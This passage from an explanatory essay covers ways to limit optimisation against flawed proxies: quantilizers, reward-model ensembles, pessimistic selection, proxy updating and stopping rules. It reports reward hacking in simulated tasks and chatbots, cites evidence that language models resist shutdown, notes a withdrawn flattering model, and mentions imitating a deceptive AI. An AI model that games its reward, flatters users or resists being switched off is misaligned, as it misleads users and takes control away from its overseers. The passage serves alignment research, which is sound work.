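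A fixed limit also prevents good changes from accumulating. A service that improves by 1 per cent with each of 100 revisions becomes 2.7 times as good, and a strict cap could prevent most of that gain. People could instead extend the limit whenever a comparison with the original shows a real improvement. For the lake, even extending the limit this way would be unsafe without some evidence of where the threshold lies, because the fish look equally healthy at 50 tonnes and at 99.

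## Ways to limit optimisation and what they cost

A limit on KL divergence caps the total change in a system's behaviour, but it can still let a rare, destructive action become thousands of times as common. It also fails badly when a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Another approach caps how much more likely any single action may become.

### Choosing at random among the best options

Jessica Taylor proposed such a method while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. She called it a quantilizer, and it works in three steps:

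1. Start from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is.
2. Rank the actions by proxy score.
3. Choose at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative odds of the actions in it.

With q = 1 this simply imitates the reference distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches maximisation.

Let p(a) be the ordinary probability of action a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions below the cut-off have a probability of zero, and actions above it have p(a)/q, so Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and c(a) is never negative, then

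expected harm = Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ p(a) · c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference distribution, even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in a million and q is 0.001, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in a thousand, and it reaches that rate only if every disastrous action scores in the top thousandth. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, adds that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected score.

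Best-of-n has a similar guarantee. It can choose an action only if at least one of the n draws produces it, which happens with probability at most n · p(a). Picking the best of 1,000 answers therefore can't make any answer more than 1,000 times as likely as it is in a single draw.

In the railway example with 20 switches, a maximiser always chose the one crash that had wrongly received the highest score. If the reference distribution sets the switches at random, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 chooses at random among the roughly 1,050 highest-scoring settings and crashes about one time in a thousand. Cross and colleagues say their results favour designs such as quantilizers over relying only on training before deployment.

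*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees the wrong reward in some states. The agent wanders until it has visited every state, then picks one at random from those with a high observed reward and stays there. If only a few states are corrupt, it loses little on average. But it has to visit every state first, so the method suits only worlds where no visit does lasting damage.

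### Repeated use

A quantilizer that causes a disaster in one decision in a thousand has a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one disaster over 1,000 independent decisions. Sampling directly from the reference distribution, where the risk is one in a million per decision, would have a 0.1 per cent chance.

The bound becomes much weaker if harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose a system presses ten keys on a keypad, and one ten-digit code opens a dam's floodgates. Pressing keys at random enters that code one time in ten billion. But if the proxy happens to rank the correct digit highest at each press, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 for each press enters the code every time, because making each of the ten presses ten times as likely makes the whole sequence ten billion times as likely.

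Developers could instead apply q to the whole sequence, so that the system chooses among the top tenth of all ten-digit sequences. It would then enter the code at most one time in a billion. But this leaves very little optimisation for each decision. If 1,000 decisions have independent scores that follow a bell curve, choosing from the top thousandth at each decision raises the average score per decision by 3.37 standard deviations. Choosing from the top thousandth of whole sequences raises it by only 0.11.

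*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* offers a compromise for agents that act over many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty that adds up from step to step, and its algorithm finds a suitable policy about as easily as ordinary optimisation. Assuming that harm adds up this way excludes cases like the keypad, where no single press does any harm.

### Hidden harms and hidden benefits

How small should q be? Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. He assumes that people's demonstrations of a task have an average hidden loss of at most k. If the hidden part can only lower performance, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

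average score of the top fraction q − k/q.

Suppose scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and k is 0.01.

| Fraction kept | Average score | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | −0.01 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.65 |
| Top 3% | 2.27 | 1.93 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | −6.63 |

Keeping about the top 2.6 per cent gives the best guarantee. If k were ten times smaller, the best choice would be about the top 0.3 per cent. Developers can only guess at the right fraction because k measures losses that the score doesn't capture.

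The guarantee disappears if actions can also have hidden benefits of unlimited size. Suppose 1 per cent of ordinary plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1 per cent have a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless on average. But if the harmful plans have the highest scores, a quantilizer that keeps the top 1 per cent loses 100 every time. Carey proves that only pure imitation has a guarantee in this situation. If instead hidden losses are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximisation, never from a quantilizer in between.

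In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey doubts that hidden benefits are limited in fully general tasks, because an action's later effects could be enormously good or bad. He leaves open whether any important task meets the conditions for quantilizing.

He also tested the method on three simulated tasks where maximising the proxy went wrong. A car that earned points for being far to the right stayed on the right-hand hill instead of driving to the finish. A hopping robot that earned points for leaning forward fell over. A pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers, which scored well but wasn't how the designer wanted it to play.

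Quantilizers trained on human demonstrations beat the maximisers on all three tasks. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving and pinball. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. One likely difficulty is that a quantilizer has fewer examples to learn from. For example, the top 1 per cent of the 380 recorded pinball games is fewer than four games.

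A commenter on Carey's post suggested that the same reasoning supports pass/fail targets for people. If teachers earn a bonus for reaching a threshold, good teachers can expect to pass without teaching to the test, while bad ones still have a reason to game it. Something similar happened in Chicago, where cheating increased in low-achieving classrooms but not in others. A reply pointed out that nothing limits how far people will exploit a measure, whereas a quantilizer's guarantee depends on such a limit.

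### Scoring pessimistically

Capping each action's probability leaves the proxy unchanged. Developers can also make the proxy more cautious by training several reward models and lowering an answer's score when the models' ratings of it differ.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways to combine the scores of five models. To see how they differ, suppose all five models score answer A at 2, while four score answer B at 0.5 and the fifth scores it at 9.

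| Combined score | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 2.2 |
| Lowest of the five | 2 | 0.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | −3.58 |

Averaging the scores lets one faulty model determine the result, and the other two rules prevent this. If every answer has at least one model that doesn't overrate it, then every answer, including the chosen one, is at least as good as its lowest score. However, if B really were brilliant and only one model scored it highly, both cautious rules would reject it.

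Coste and colleagues followed the method of Gao and colleagues, but in some runs they mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With best-of-n, neither cautious rule overoptimised at up to 12,500 draws, but averaging did when labels were noisy. Ensembles raised the final gold reward by about 30 per cent with clean labels and by up to about 75 per cent with noisy ones. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but needed a small KL penalty to stop it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

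These five models started from the same pretrained network, so they may have shared errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Two reward models from different pretrained networks picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time, although all 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. For summaries of Reddit posts, those selected by one of the largest reward models beat unselected ones 85.3 per cent of the time. The rate was 87.3 per cent when five of these reward models with a shared pretrained network made the selection together, and 90 per cent when the five came from separate networks.

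Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning against one of them, the share of a chatbot's answers that contained lists rose from about 8 per cent in the training data to roughly 50 per cent. Summaries doubled in length. Models trained to write factually accurate summaries left out numbers, which avoided getting them wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward models tend to disagree about borderline cases, but may all make the same mistake about answers far from their training data. Their disagreement is therefore least useful as a warning under heavy optimisation, which is when developers need a warning most.

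Adding more models can't fix this, because averaging reduces independent errors but not shared ones. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, for language models, optimising the average of an ensemble without shared bias comes to match optimising the gold reward as the ensemble grows. If the models share a bias, optimisation converges on whatever behaviour the biased average favours. Ensembles also need extra memory and computing power, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to estimate uncertainty from a single reward model.

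Pessimism can also change how a system selects answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-n can perform as well as any method if n is chosen ideally and the original model produces good answers often enough, but that it exploits errors in the score if n is too large. Their alternative draws many answers and accepts one at random, with odds that depend on how far its score exceeds a threshold. They prove that drawing more answers never makes this method perform worse.

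Gans's three outputs show why this can help. Suppose the threshold is 0.5. Output B scores below it, while A and C exceed it by 0.12 and 0.14. Because A is much more common than C, the method chooses A about 95 per cent of the time, for an expected true score of 0.88. More draws don't change these odds, whereas under best-of-n they make C steadily more likely and move the expected true score towards 0.40. But with a threshold of 0.62 or higher, only C would remain, so someone still has to decide how cautious to be.

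### Replacing the proxy or stopping

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest updating the proxy as conditions change. At each stage, the proxy counts only the features with the highest and lowest sensitivity (true value gained per extra unit of budget). The optimiser trades one for the other while everything else stays constant. People then measure the sensitivities again and build a new proxy.

Suppose true value is the sum of happiness, beauty and knowledge, each extra unit of a feature doubles the resources that feature requires, and total resources can't exceed 28. A society has 4 units of happiness, 3 of beauty and 2 of knowledge. Its true value is 9, and it uses 16 + 8 + 4 resources. Knowledge takes the fewest resources to increase and happiness the most. Trading happiness for knowledge until both reach 3.32 raises true value to 9.64. Beauty then takes the fewest resources to increase, and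 trading some knowledge for beauty raises true value to 9.66. The highest possible true value is 9.67. Maximising happiness alone would have left the society with 4.70 units of happiness and no beauty or knowledge.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best achievable state if Compactness holds. Neth objects that the process requires people to measure every feature at some stage, to know how much each contributes to true value, and to keep some things constant that they may be unable to measure.

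Neth offers a less demanding rule, which he calls "chill optimization". People build the best proxy they can and optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop, look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. But the rule doesn't guarantee that they will reach the best state, or even improve on the status quo, since true value may fall from the first step.

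How much the rule protects people depends on how quickly they notice a decline. In the example with happiness and beauty, a society that starts with both at 3, for a value of 6, reaches a peak of 6.58. If people notice the decline after happiness has risen another 0.1 units, they stop at 6.52. If they notice after another 0.5 units, they stop at 5.68, which is worse than where they started.

Neth doubts that people will reliably notice in time, and adds that a government may have legal or institutional reasons to carry on even after noticing. With an AI system, stopping requires the system to let people switch it off. Neth cites some evidence that language models resist being switched off, though it is unclear how much of this is role-play. He still considers this problem more tractable than building the best proxy for every situation. OpenAI stopped fairly successfully when it withdrew the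 flattering version of GPT-4o, because the problem was visible within days and the company could restore the old model.

### Uncertainty about what is valuable

Perhaps the mistake is to treat the proxy as certain. Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that maximising expected value can avoid Goodhart's law if people include what they know about their own uncertainty. They know, for example, that their list of values may be incomplete and that each addition of the same thing usually matters less than the last. The system would maximise an average over many possible accounts of true value, weighted by their probabilities.

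Suppose a planner is sure that happiness matters but thinks beauty matters with probability w. The expected value of a state with x units of happiness and y units of beauty is then x + w·y. With w at 50 per cent, the planner makes the same choice as it would using the earlier proxy that counted happiness double, and loses less than 3 per cent of the best possible value. With w at 10 per cent, the planner keeps 0.86 units of beauty and reaches a true value of 5.05. Below about 5 per cent, the planner gives up all beauty, just as it would if it ignored beauty entirely.

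Diminishing returns greatly affect how much beauty the planner keeps. If true value is the sum of the logarithms of happiness and beauty, losing all the beauty is infinitely bad, so the planner keeps about half a unit of it even if w is only 1 per cent. This supports Armstrong's view that a maximiser can behave moderately without any special restraint.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objects in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the approach works only if the probabilities are good enough. If the list of possibilities leaves out beauty, w is zero and diminishing returns don't help. Adding "something else we haven't thought of" to the list isn't enough, because the planner also needs to know how that unknown thing changes with each action.

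Demski argues that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully solve even regressional Goodhart. In principle, a planner who knows how noisy each score is can solve it by discounting the noisier ones. Suppose true values have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. One plan scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 4. The expected true values are 2 and 0.8, so the planner should choose the first plan. But a planner who wrongly believes that both errors have a variance of 0.5 estimates the second plan's value at 2.67 and chooses it. With errors like this, selection favours plans whose noise the planner has underestimated.

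The defence of Armstrong's approach is that every method relies on some assumption. A quantilizer doesn't need a list of possible values, but it relies on ordinary behaviour having little hidden harm. An ensemble relies on its models having different errors. Which assumption is safer depends on the task. Someone choosing between medical treatments may be able to list nearly everything patients care about, but have no safe record of past practice to imitate. For household chores, there may be a safe record to imitate, even if it's hard to list everything people care about. Developers can also combine the methods by letting a system maximise an uncertain model of value while capping how much more likely it makes any action than ordinary behaviour would.

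### What restraint costs

A cap on unusual actions applies to good ones too. If ordinary researchers would propose a certain cure one time in a billion, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 proposes it at most one time in a million. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that a quantilizer built from a language model that imitates people is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. Asking the model to imitate an extremely capable person would help, but the new reference distribution would be less certain to be safe. With enough samples, the model might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a good scientist.

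A commenter on that post considers the safety of the reference distribution a bigger problem than the loss of performance. With q = 0.001, ordinary behaviour has to be a thousand times safer than the result developers want. If ordinary behaviour causes a disaster one time in a thousand, the bound allows the quantilizer to cause one every time. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the ordinary rate is below one in a million, developers would need about three million trials without a disaster, and they would have to be able to recognise one. The LessWrong forum's entry *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build.

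Limiting optimisation can also take a lot of compute. The simplest quantilizer draws about 1/q samples to gain log₂(1/q) bits of optimisation, so a thousand samples give about 10 bits and a million give about 20. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes that this method would probably perform worse than larger models with longer training. Developers might avoid repeated sampling by training a new model on the selected answers, as the commenter suggests. But if they then used the new model as the reference distribution for another round, they would reset the baseline, and the caps from each round would multiply.

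Whether limiting optimisation puts a company at a disadvantage depends on how customers judge its product. If they can judge true value, a rival that overoptimises its proxy loses them because its product gets worse. If they judge by something close to the proxy, such as how pleasant a chatbot's answers feel, the rival attracts them at first, and the careful company may come under pressure to overoptimise too.

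One company's restraint also can't limit the harm that others do. Suppose four companies each have an independent 50 per cent chance of causing a disaster if they optimise without limits, and a one in a thousand chance if they hold back. If none holds back, the chance of at least one disaster is 94 per cent. If three hold back, it is still 50 per cent, and if all four do, it is 0.4 per cent.
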